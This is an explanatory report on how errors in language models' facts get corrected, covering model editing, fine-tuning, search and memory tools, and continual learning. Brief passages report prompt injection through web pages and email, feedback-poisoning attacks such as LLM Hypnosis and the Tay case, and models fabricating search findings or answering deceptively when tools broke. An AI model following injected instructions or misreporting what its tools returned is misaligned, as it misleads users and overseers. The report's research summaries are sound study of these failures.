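If this share is 0, the other subject is unaffected. If it is 0.3 for a museum with a similar name, that museum's value moves by 30% of the same change, which might be enough to change the date the model gives for it too.

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands together. For each layer it edits, it computes

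ΔW = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

K contains the keys of all the facts to change, R contains the differences between the desired and current values, and C₀ represents the knowledge to preserve. With a larger C₀, the edit preserves old knowledge better but fits the new facts less exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, it edits six layers in turn, and each supplies about a sixth of the change.

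### Four tests of an edit

| Test | Question after the edit | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy: does the edit work? | "When did the museum open?" | 1978 |
| Generalization: does it hold under rewording? | "In what year did the museum first admit visitors?" | 1978 |
| Specificity: does it leave other facts alone? | "When did the museum across the street open?" | The same as before |
| Consequences: do related answers change? | "How old was the museum in 2000?" | 22 |

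Early research concentrated on the first three. Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact, which inserts false statements into a model, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, because the model is unlikely to produce them before the edit. The table gives the results for GPT-J as percentages.

| Method | Facts edited in the same model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
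| No edit | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

This is a lenient way to score edits, because the model passes if it gives the desired answer a higher probability than one alternative, even if it would write something else. A model that chose between the two at random would score 50%, so ROME's results after 10,000 edits are no better than chance.

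### Consequences that don't follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes related facts. For example, if a model is edited to give Prince another sibling, it should include that sibling's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions that relied on facts the model could already state correctly.

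Models edited with ROME, MEMIT or an older method called MEND answered an average of between 38% and 66% of questions correctly, depending on the model and the facts. They did well when a question used another name for the same subject, but much worse when it required reasoning. On questions about what logically followed from an edit, GPT-J edited with ROME got 53.8% right for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more connected facts.

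Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, it outperformed ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. The models in this study are old, but the result suggests that a model can reason more easily with a fact in its prompt than with one inserted into a layer.

The order of the layers may explain some of the failures. To answer a question in two steps, a model may recall the first fact in one layer and use it to find the second in a later layer. If the edit is in a late layer, the new fact can arrive too late for the second step. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "hopping too late" in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They found that redundant edits roughly doubled ROME's accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of at least 15.5 points, but made the text less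 natural and affected more unrelated facts. Edited models also sometimes gave the new fact when the question asked for something else. For example, a model might answer "1978" when asked for the museum's age.

Each direction of a fact also has to be edited separately. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark does not teach it to answer "the Space Needle" when asked to name Seattle's iconic landmark. An edited model might also say that the museum opened in 1978 but still date its 25th anniversary to 2012, as if it had opened in 1987.

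### Lower success under realistic tests

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing for its intended purpose, correcting a model's wrong answers. They compiled 19,249 questions from three standard collections and tested six editing methods. On Llama-2-7b-chat, single edits produced a correct answer in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

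Much of the difference came from two practices in earlier testing. As the model generated each token of its answer, the software supplied the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake could not lead to another. The software also stopped the model once its answer was as long as the correct one. Without this cutoff, edited models often repeated themselves or added something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In Llama-3-8b, letting the model end its own answers lowered ROME's success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%.

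The 38.5% average understates how well the best methods did because it includes GRACE, which scored 1.2%. Simple fine-tuning scored 61.1% and ROME 58.5%, so even these methods failed on about four of every ten questions after a single edit.

The results were far worse after 1,000 edits made one at a time. With simple fine-tuning, three models still averaged 40.5% correct, but with the other methods the average was about 3%. ROME fell to 0.1%, and the models edited with it also lost nearly all their correct answers to unrelated questions. Later edits overwrote earlier ones, and new edits succeeded less and less often. All the models had 7 or 8 billion weights, so the damage could be different in much larger ones.

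Editing can also damage a model in ways that ordinary quizzes miss. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026) describes a model that answered multiple-choice questions as well as before after 1,000 edits, but was substantially worse at judging which retrieved document to rely on. A chatbot with this fault might have learned the museum's correct date but still give a wrong one it found online.

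### Better editing methods

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, which shares several authors with *The Mirage of Model Editing*, traced part of the problem to the training method. Earlier studies had trained on each fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly, as in normal training, prevented this. With 1,000 facts, this change alone raised one method's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7% in Llama-3-8B and from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral-7B.

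The full method, LocFT-BF, trains on small batches of facts and usually changes one matrix in a late layer. It handled 100,000 edits and worked on models with up to 72 billion weights without reducing their general abilities. But it is closer to a small retraining run than to changing one entry. To add a new correction, the developer has to train again on all the earlier corrections as well, or wait until there are enough new ones for a batch.

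Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found a way to avoid this repetition. In their comparison, MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000 successive edits, although editing all the facts together still worked at 10,000. They derived an update that adds one fact at a time but gives the same weights as editing all the facts together, apart from rounding errors. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the total change to the weights stays within a fixed limit. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits.

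However, matching the result of a joint edit may not be enough. In the realistic tests from *The Mirage of Model Editing*, MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits together, but still got fewer than 30% right. According to *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), another method, RLSEdit, also remained stable up to 10,000 edits, but only in tests on models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

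After an edit, a model may still reason its way back to the old fact. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which a model states the new fact, then retracts it and answers from the old one. *CRANE* (2026) found similar conflicts in reasoning models that handle both images and text. Methods that changed the weights enough for an edit to hold when questions were reworded also destroyed the models' step-by-step reasoning format. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports substantial gains from editing the wider set of components that a model uses for multi-step questions, rather than treating each fact as a separate item.

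### Fine-tuning on new facts

A developer could instead include the museum's date in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the side effects of this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question many times and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

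The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. Its accuracy on test questions was roughly

36.9 + 7.3a − 8.3b,

where a is the share of the training examples that were known facts the model had fitted, and b is the share that were unknown facts it had fitted. Suppose half the examples are known and half unknown. Accuracy is about 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half, but falls to 36.4% once it has fitted the rest. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, but it also meant that the model had learned few of the new facts.

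The chatbot already answers 1978 three times in ten, so Gekhman and colleagues would call the museum's date "weakly known" rather than unknown. The right answer to a weakly known fact appears in some samples but is never the model's first choice. Training on such facts can also do harm. When a model was trained only on weakly known facts, its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before was 95.0% if training stopped early, but 73.5% after 50 passes through the set. With only unknown facts, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. One museum date among thousands of other examples would have a much smaller effect.

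Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the problem in newer open models and reduced it. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from the answers of an earlier copy of the model, much like the divergence penalty in RLHF. With this penalty, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

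They traced the forgetting to similar names. After learning that an invented place called Bergadena was in Greece, a model could make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new subjects had random codes for names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. ROME has a similar weakness because an edit spreads to subjects with overlapping keys. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that learning new facts reduced a model's attention to the important names in a question. Adding a few known facts late in training largely reversed this.

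### Do companies edit single facts?

The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail involved new system prompts, software changes, further training and a return to older weights. None involved editing a single fact in a model, though they or another major developer may have done so without describing it. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training.

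A company that edited a released model would have to test it again for damage, even if it had changed only one museum's date. Retrieval is a strong alternative. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared ways of giving models large numbers of updated facts and found that retrieval far outperformed specialized editing methods, although it required more computation per answer. Among the methods that required no extra computation per answer, simple repeated fine-tuning did better than specialized editing once there were many facts to update.

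## What can search, calculators and memory correct at once?

A chatbot that looks up the museum's opening date can answer 1978 today, even if it would still answer 1987 from its weights alone. Search engines, calculators and stored notes are tools, which are programs outside the model that put information in its context window. They can correct an answer within seconds, but only if the model calls the right tool and relies on the result.

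### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so the software around it has to run the tool.

1. The app puts a description of each tool into the context window, including its name, its purpose and the input it needs.
2. The user asks when the museum opened. Instead of an answer, the model writes a request in a fixed format, naming the search tool and a query such as "city museum opening year".
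3. The software recognizes the request, pauses the model and runs the search.
4. The software adds the results to the context window. Each result usually has a title, a web address and a short extract called a snippet.
5. The model continues from this longer text. It can request the full text of the museum's page, or answer straight away.

The result then affects the model just as a user's correction in the chat does.

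### How retrieval finds the right page

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system splits documents into short passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the system scores the passages against it and inserts the best few into the model's context window. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) used an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and usually gave the model the top five.

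Some systems score passages with BM25, a standard formula that gives higher scores to passages that share words with the question, especially rare ones. A word found in n of N passages gets a weight of roughly ln(N/n). If a museum's name appears in only 20 passages out of 21 million, it has a weight of about 13.9, compared with about 3.7 for a word like "opened" that might appear in 500,000. Other systems use a model to turn questions and passages into vectors, then pick the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. This can match "When did the museum first admit visitors?" to a passage that says its doors opened in 1978.

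Suppose the museum's website had the digits in the wrong order. Once the staff correct the page and the search engine indexes it again, every chatbot that looks up the date can find 1978. This also helps users of old models, such as the travel app that stays with Fable 5. Until the page is indexed again, the search engine may keep returning the old text, and other websites that copied the wrong year may never correct it.

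### Which tool helps with which error

| Error | Useful tool | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent or obscure fact | Web search | The museum's opening date | The page is wrong or out of date |
| Arithmetic | Calculator or code | The sum of two 40-digit numbers | The model miscopies the result |
| Procedure with many steps | Code | A free hour among 15 meetings | The model writes the wrong program |
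| Private record | Database, or a connection to the user's email | The date of a customer's last order | The record is wrong, or the model has no access to it |

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 kinds of tasks involving calculations, facts and long procedures. Without tools, six open models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks but 15.5% of the hard ones, which the researchers had designed to require tools. Some of the hard tasks involved invented events, which no training data could contain.

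Arithmetic shows why a tool can be better than more training. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code. Many errors came from columns that add up to 9 or 10, where models wrongly carried a 1 or failed to carry one. Two random 100-digit numbers have about 19 such columns. If a model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, it has an 83% chance of getting them all right.

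A short program adds the numbers exactly. When Gemini could run code, its few remaining errors came from not using the tool or copying the result incorrectly. *Close enough?* (2026) likewise notes that commercial chatbots often use tools for large calculations but still make mistakes.

Tools that read private records or web pages also create a security risk. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and the model may follow them. OpenAI trains its models to ignore such instructions. After GPT-5 has read data from a connected service, such as the user's email, it can open only stored copies of web pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to send that data out.

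### The same models with and without tools

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models in August 2026 with the search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic provide. The test included 783 questions about facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs and 288 questions whose answers had changed since then, such as who currently runs a company. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Recent facts, with search | Recent facts, with Kale's own search program |
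|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 88.1 |

Search helped every model, especially the smaller ones, and cost about one cent per question. But even GPT-5 still got more than a quarter of the answers about recent facts wrong. Kale's own program did much better. It always ran a Google search and had the model summarize the titles and snippets of the top two results before answering. The models could therefore use good evidence, and much of the weakness lay in how they searched or in the search tools.

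Search also made the models overconfident. GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points without search and 17 with it. For Sonnet 4.6, the gap rose from 8 points to 21.

Search helped a newer model with recent facts. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, claims about facts that had changed after its training. Each claim stated either the current fact or the outdated one. Of the claims it agreed to judge, Luna got 55.7% right without search, little better than guessing, and 97.5% right with it. It declined to judge far more claims without search.

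The benefit is smaller when the model already knows most of the answers. When GPT-5's reasoning model wrote biographies of well-known people, OpenAI found errors in 3.7% of its claims without browsing and 1.0% with browsing. On *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with search, code and other tools. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test, to keep the model from inflating its score by finding the test's answers online.

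*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search generally helped models detect and correct false statements more than extra reasoning did. Strong models gained little from search, and some weaker models with search still did worse than the best models without it.

### Why a search can still give the wrong answer

In Kale's test on recent facts, the models did not search on 6% to 13% of the questions and got all of those wrong. GPT-5 skipped the search on 23 questions, which accounted for more than a quarter of its errors.

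Kale also found that when Sonnet 4.6 searched and still answered wrongly, about 44% of the errors came from badly worded queries, 40% from outdated or inadequate sources, and 16% from a failure to use good evidence. Sonnet 4.6 was right 76% of the time after one search but only 27% of the time after two, probably because it searched again mainly when the first search had gone badly. Kale allowed no more than two searches, so a model that could keep searching might recover more often.

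On August 8, 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, read only the snippets of the 18 results, and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

Luna answered 53.6% of its prompts this way, without opening a page. In a separate comparison of seven model setups given the same search results, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For questions about which club an athlete plays for, about 70% of the result lists had a snippet naming the old club, and about as many had one naming the new club. A search for the museum could likewise return a travel blog's "opened in 1987" alongside the museum's own page.

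Opening the page may not fully explain the difference, since weaker models could also open fewer pages. In a more direct test, researchers gave models 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. When Gemma-4-31b had to find the right page itself, it opened no pages and accepted 14 claims, but it accepted none when the page was put in its context window. The smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 claims when given the page, down from 16 of 49.

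Models can ignore good evidence. Qwen3-8B's remaining errors occurred even though the text it was given contained the right answer. To find out why, Walters and colleagues estimated which club the model favored at each layer. When it failed, it favored the new club at first in the upper layers, then switched to the old one in the last few. A chatbot could similarly read 1978 on the museum's page and still write 1987. In another task, where models had to find the outdated line in a list of facts, repeating the question after each opened page fixed 26% of failures.

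### When the search finds nothing

A search tool normally returns its best matches even if none contains the answer. The model then gets irrelevant passages and no sign that the search failed. Chandradevan and colleagues tested what happens next by deleting the Wikipedia articles relevant to 557 questions from their index.

They compared the ordinary setup with two variations. In the first, the tool returned a short message stating that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. In the second, the tool was unchanged, but the system prompt instructed the model to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model abstained, averaged over the two question sets.

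| Model | Ordinary tool | Message from the tool | Instruction in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 94 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 100 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 57 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 21 |

The two strongest models nearly always ignored the message and answered from memory. They answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 43% incorrectly, though the strict scoring probably counted some correct answers as wrong. If they had abstained, they would have avoided the wrong answers but also given up the right ones. Still, a user who sees that the chatbot has searched may assume its answer came from the results.

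Real search tools also can't detect with certainty that they have failed. A simple detector based on BM25 scores flagged only 16% to 37% of the unanswerable questions. A language model that checked the passages flagged 61% to 71%, but it also rejected the results for about a third of the questions whose answers were in the index.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found the same trade-off more broadly. Search made models more accurate on questions that have answers but less likely to decline to answer questions that don't. Search results that included evidence against an answer helped models decline.

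### What memory features can correct

A memory feature retrieves notes about one user. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot's answer as f(θ, M, q), where θ is the model's weights, M is the information stored outside the model and q is the user's request. Saving a correction changes M for one user but not θ, which all users share.

A typical memory system turns conversations into short entries, such as "The city museum opened in 1978", then indexes and retrieves them like any other documents. A user's correction therefore helps only if the system saves and retrieves it and the model then uses it. If the user later asks for "things to do on Sunday", the system may not retrieve the note about the museum, and the chatbot could mention the wrong year, 1987, in passing.

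Mistakes can last in the same way. Suppose the user who wrongly insisted on 1968 asked the chatbot to remember it. The note would return whenever that user asked about the museum, presenting 1968 as something the user had already established. Even a new model that had learned the right year would receive the note, so the error could persist until the user or the software changed or deleted it. A system that summarizes chats automatically might also save the chatbot's wrong answer, 1987, if it missed the correction that followed.

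Learning from criticism is harder for a chatbot than remembering a date. Ai and colleagues tested whether chatbots can do it, using tasks from 11 existing datasets, including legal questions, research ideas and creative writing. A language model played the user and commented on the chatbot's answers to one group of tasks. The researchers then gave the chatbot different tasks to see whether the stored comments helped.

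One study compared three specialized memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, with simple retrieval from the raw conversations. All used the small model Qwen3-8B. Some kind of memory usually helped, but none of the specialized systems consistently did better than simple retrieval. For tasks with short requests and long answers, the model did best with no memory. MemoryOS usually needed more than 17 seconds to store the material for one task, and Mem0 was too slow to finish some groups of tasks.

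The specialized systems did beat simple BM25 retrieval on Locomo, a set of questions about long past conversations, which is the kind of task they were designed for. Ai and colleagues think the systems did poorly on other tasks because they stored feedback as if it were a list of facts. A fact such as "The museum opened in 1978" is useful whenever someone asks about the museum, but feedback such as "Your summary left out the main objection" is useful only if the system recognizes a later task where the same advice applies.

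The comments came from a simulated user, although human annotators found them hard to tell from real ones. Stronger models may make better use of their notes than Qwen3-8B did.

### Training models to use tools

Developers use the same methods to teach models to use tools as they do to improve other answers. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that required several Wikipedia searches. Accuracy was 53.0% after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples written by a larger model, 49.3% after reinforcement learning alone, and 55.2% after both.

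*Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model with only 400 million weights that learned to search as early as pre-training. On FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts, it got 6.0% right without search and 21.8% with it.

The wrong reward can teach a model to misuse its tools. Search-R1, one of the models that Chandradevan and colleagues tested, was trained to search with a reward for correct answers only. When its searches found nothing, the model searched more often but declined to answer less than 1% of the questions. In 72% of the cases where it then answered wrongly, its reasoning mentioned a finding that no search had returned.

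Zhang, Fan and colleagues therefore added a reward for abstaining that depends on the question. It starts at 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's earlier success rate on that question and γ controls how willing the model is to answer. They got the best balance with γ = 0.2. For the museum question, with a success rate of 0.3, abstaining would earn about 0.21 points, compared with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward falls if the model abstains too often overall.

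| Result | Reward for right answers only | With the abstention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, share of all questions | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Abstained | 1.2% | 19.2% |
| Wrong | 43.6% | 27.9% |
| Right, share of questions answered | 55.9% | 66.2% |

The model avoided more than a third of its wrong answers and lost few right ones. A fixed reward for abstaining was much harder to set. Without the initial fine-tuning, a reward of just 0.05 made the model abstain on 99.9% of the questions.

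*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed the step after retrieval. It gave two small models five fixed passages per question and penalized wrong answers more heavily when the model had assigned them a high probability. It rewarded abstaining more when the model's other attempts at the same question were mostly wrong. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8% compared with the original models.

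The table compares CalibraRL with TruthRL's simpler reward, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model and method | Right, share of questions answered | Right or abstained, share of all questions | Right minus wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TruthRL | 64.6% | 79.7% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, CalibraRL | 68.7% | 85.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 60.3% | 77.1% | 15.4% |
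| Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL | 65.2% | 80.8% | 20.9% |

For Llama, the last column hardly changed because the model mostly became more cautious. Judging by its scores on NaturalQuestions, it abstained on about 61% of questions with CalibraRL and 47% with TruthRL, while its share of right answers fell from about 34% to 27%. Qwen's improvement was more convincing because its right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by a larger margin than before.

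Models also need training to handle broken tools. During GPT-5's training, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not finish the task. In a test with broken browsing tools, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3.

Models can also call tools too often. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls for 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly lowered their average accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, because they also skipped calls they needed. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it needed a tool, and began the model's reply with a sentence that matched the prediction. This cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples did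 not reliably reduce calls.

A complaint about a failed search can therefore still be useful for training. If a chatbot's search results included the museum's page but it answered 1987 from a travel blog's snippet, training it on an example of opening the museum's page could also help it answer questions about many other museums.

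## Why do deployed models not learn from each conversation as it happens?

A chatbot that learned in real time would change its weights during a conversation or just after it, and the change would last. If one user corrected the museum's date to 1978, the next person to ask would get 1978 even with search and memory turned off. In-context learning and saved notes don't meet this definition because they don't change the weights. Continual learning is a broader term for repeatedly updating a model's weights from new experience while keeping its old abilities. It includes systems that update every few hours or overnight.

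Deployed models don't learn from each conversation mainly because an update can damage their other abilities, and there is too little time to check what the model is learning. Speed is a smaller obstacle, since ROME, a model-editing method, can change a fact in about four seconds.

### How new training overwrites old skills

Training a model on something new tends to make it worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this happens. Its old task is to output u + v, which should equal 10. Its new task is to output u alone, which should equal 8. Both weights start at 5.

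| Training | u | v | Old task (right answer: 10) | New task (right answer: 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| New task only | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| New task, with a penalty for changing either weight | 6.5 | 5 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Both tasks together | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Training on the new task alone raises u to 8 but leaves v unchanged, because v has no effect on the new answer. This makes the old answer wrong. Lowering v to 2 as well would solve both tasks.

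In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in a language model with 2 million weights. They trained it to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

### Replay, penalties and adapters

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, as in the last row of the table. *MSSR* (2026) describes it as particularly practical for large models because it changes only the training data. But the more a model has learned, the more old material it has to train on again. Marek and colleagues avoided storing old examples by having a copy of the model generate substitutes before each new task. This eliminated forgetting in the experiment with digits and nearly eliminated it in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained to write Verilog, a language for designing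 computer chips.

Replay works less well if a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, far more than usual for its size. After that, the model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model with more spare capacity learned Spanish without this loss.

**Penalties on important weights.** A developer can instead add a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

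λ × Σ Fᵢ (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)².

Fᵢ estimates how important weight i was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic Weight Consolidation, a well-known method from 2017, works this way. In the toy model, both weights matter equally to the old task, so the penalty holds both near 5 and the model gets both answers wrong. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how lowering v would make up for raising u. Tracking every pair of weights would solve this, but a model with a billion weights has about 500 million billion pairs.

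Estimating how important each weight is takes a lot of extra computation. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate that needs less. The method treated the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks as the important ones and penalized moving them again. This consistently reduced forgetting in image-and-text models of three sizes.

Their experiments also qualify the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. On recent, varied tasks, such as reading financial charts and answering questions about medical images, it caused substantial forgetting. Luo and colleagues argue that the link between divergence and forgetting reported in *RL's Razor* (2025) is reliable only when the old and new tasks are similar. That study measured divergence on the new task, but forgetting depends on how much the model's answers to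 old tasks change.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while keeping the original ones fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

Results for adapters are mixed. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-weight model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, which resembles learning from each correction as it arrives. The model's score on other factual questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, a model trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

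*A Deafening Silence* (2026) suggests that adapters preserve old skills mainly because they usually don't change the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. In the paper's tests on the small model TinyLlama, training this layer too increased forgetting about 16-fold.

Lin and colleagues had much more success with a model that had a million memory slots, of which each token used only a few. For each new fact, they updated at most 500 slots, choosing those used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text. The model learned at least as many new facts, and its score on other questions fell by only 11%.

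These results suggest that developers can greatly reduce forgetting, though with some drawbacks. But the models were far smaller than leading chatbots, and 1,000 facts is tiny compared with the number of corrections a popular chatbot receives.

### Nobody has checked who is right

Preventing forgetting helps only if the new lesson is correct. The wording of a correction isn't enough to establish whether it came from the museum's curator or from the user who wrongly insists on 1968. In the slower pipeline, a reviewer can check the museum's records before anyone trains the model on the correction.

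False corrections also become a larger share of the total as a model improves. Suppose users correct 40% of a chatbot's wrong answers and mistakenly "correct" 2% of its right ones. If the chatbot gets 95% of 1,000 questions right, it receives 20 valid corrections and 19 false ones. If it gets 99% right, it receives 4 valid corrections and about 20 false ones, so training on every correction would do more harm than good.

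Users' approval can be a misleading training signal too. In one experiment in *Learning through Discernment*, small models served simulated customers who couldn't see the company's database. Software selected conversations for training when the customer seemed satisfied. In 80% of those conversations, the model had failed at the task and the customer had thanked it anyway.

A few bad training examples can have a large effect when a model has little else to learn from. In the same study's simulated online shop, seven models that learned from customers' reactions were trained on a failed attempt on their first night. Six of them finished with scores of 3 or less out of 100. Replay can make this worse by training the model on the mistake again.

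The strongest counterargument is that a model could learn only from results that software can check, such as a program that passes its tests. To check a fact, software could search for evidence before changing the weights. But if a search can find the museum's opening date, the chatbot could use the same search to answer the question, so changing the weights adds less. Waiting until several users report the same error would provide some protection against false corrections, but a second user may never report an error about a small museum.

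### Tay and poisoned feedback

Some users deliberately give false or abusive feedback. The best-known case involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, including one that denied the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours.

People often describe Tay as a model that internet users taught to be racist, and Microsoft's statements encouraged this view. At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to individuals. Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" after the offensive posts (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*).

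At least some of Tay's offensive posts required no learning, because its "repeat after me" function let users make it post whatever they typed. Accounts differ on what else happened. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry in MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, users skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then used abusive language with other people unprompted. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond wrote that Tay recorded, cut up and reassembled users' text, which he found difficult to call learning.

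Both accounts could be true even if Tay's weights didn't change, because a growing store of users' phrases could also spread abuse from one conversation to another. Tay shows the danger of reusing strangers' words immediately, but it is weak evidence about training a modern language model in real time, because the public evidence doesn't establish that its weights changed during those 16 hours.

More recent experiments did change a model's weights. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings from a single ordinary user could make a model trained on feedback persistently repeat false claims. The model also repeated them when answering questions unlike those the user had rated. In the setting most favorable to the attacker, the model gave the false claim in 93% of its open-ended answers, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

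The researchers simulated the training on open models with about 7 billion weights and did not attack a real product. In the main experiments, a tenth of the training data was malicious, a share that one person would struggle to reach on a service with millions of users. Companies can also limit each user's influence and look for suspicious patterns before training, but they would have no time for such checks if the model learned instantly.

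### One model for everyone or one for each user

Most users of a chatbot share the same weights, so if the model learned a museum's correct date from one user, everyone would benefit. But if a user writes, "No, my sister's surgery is on the 12th," other users should never see that information. A privacy filter that catches 98% of personal details would still miss 20,000 out of a million, and the company could not simply delete those from the weights.

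Learning from each conversation could also turn one person's preferences into everyone's default. Li and colleagues had a language model sort each part of a user's comment into one of three groups. Corrections of factual errors change the default behavior. Optional requests, such as explaining something with a cooking analogy, apply only in suitable situations. Unrelated requests aren't used for training. The researchers train separate adapters for the first two groups on the same frozen model. This can keep a personal preference from becoming the default, but the method doesn't check facts against an outside source, so a convincing false date could still be treated as a correction.

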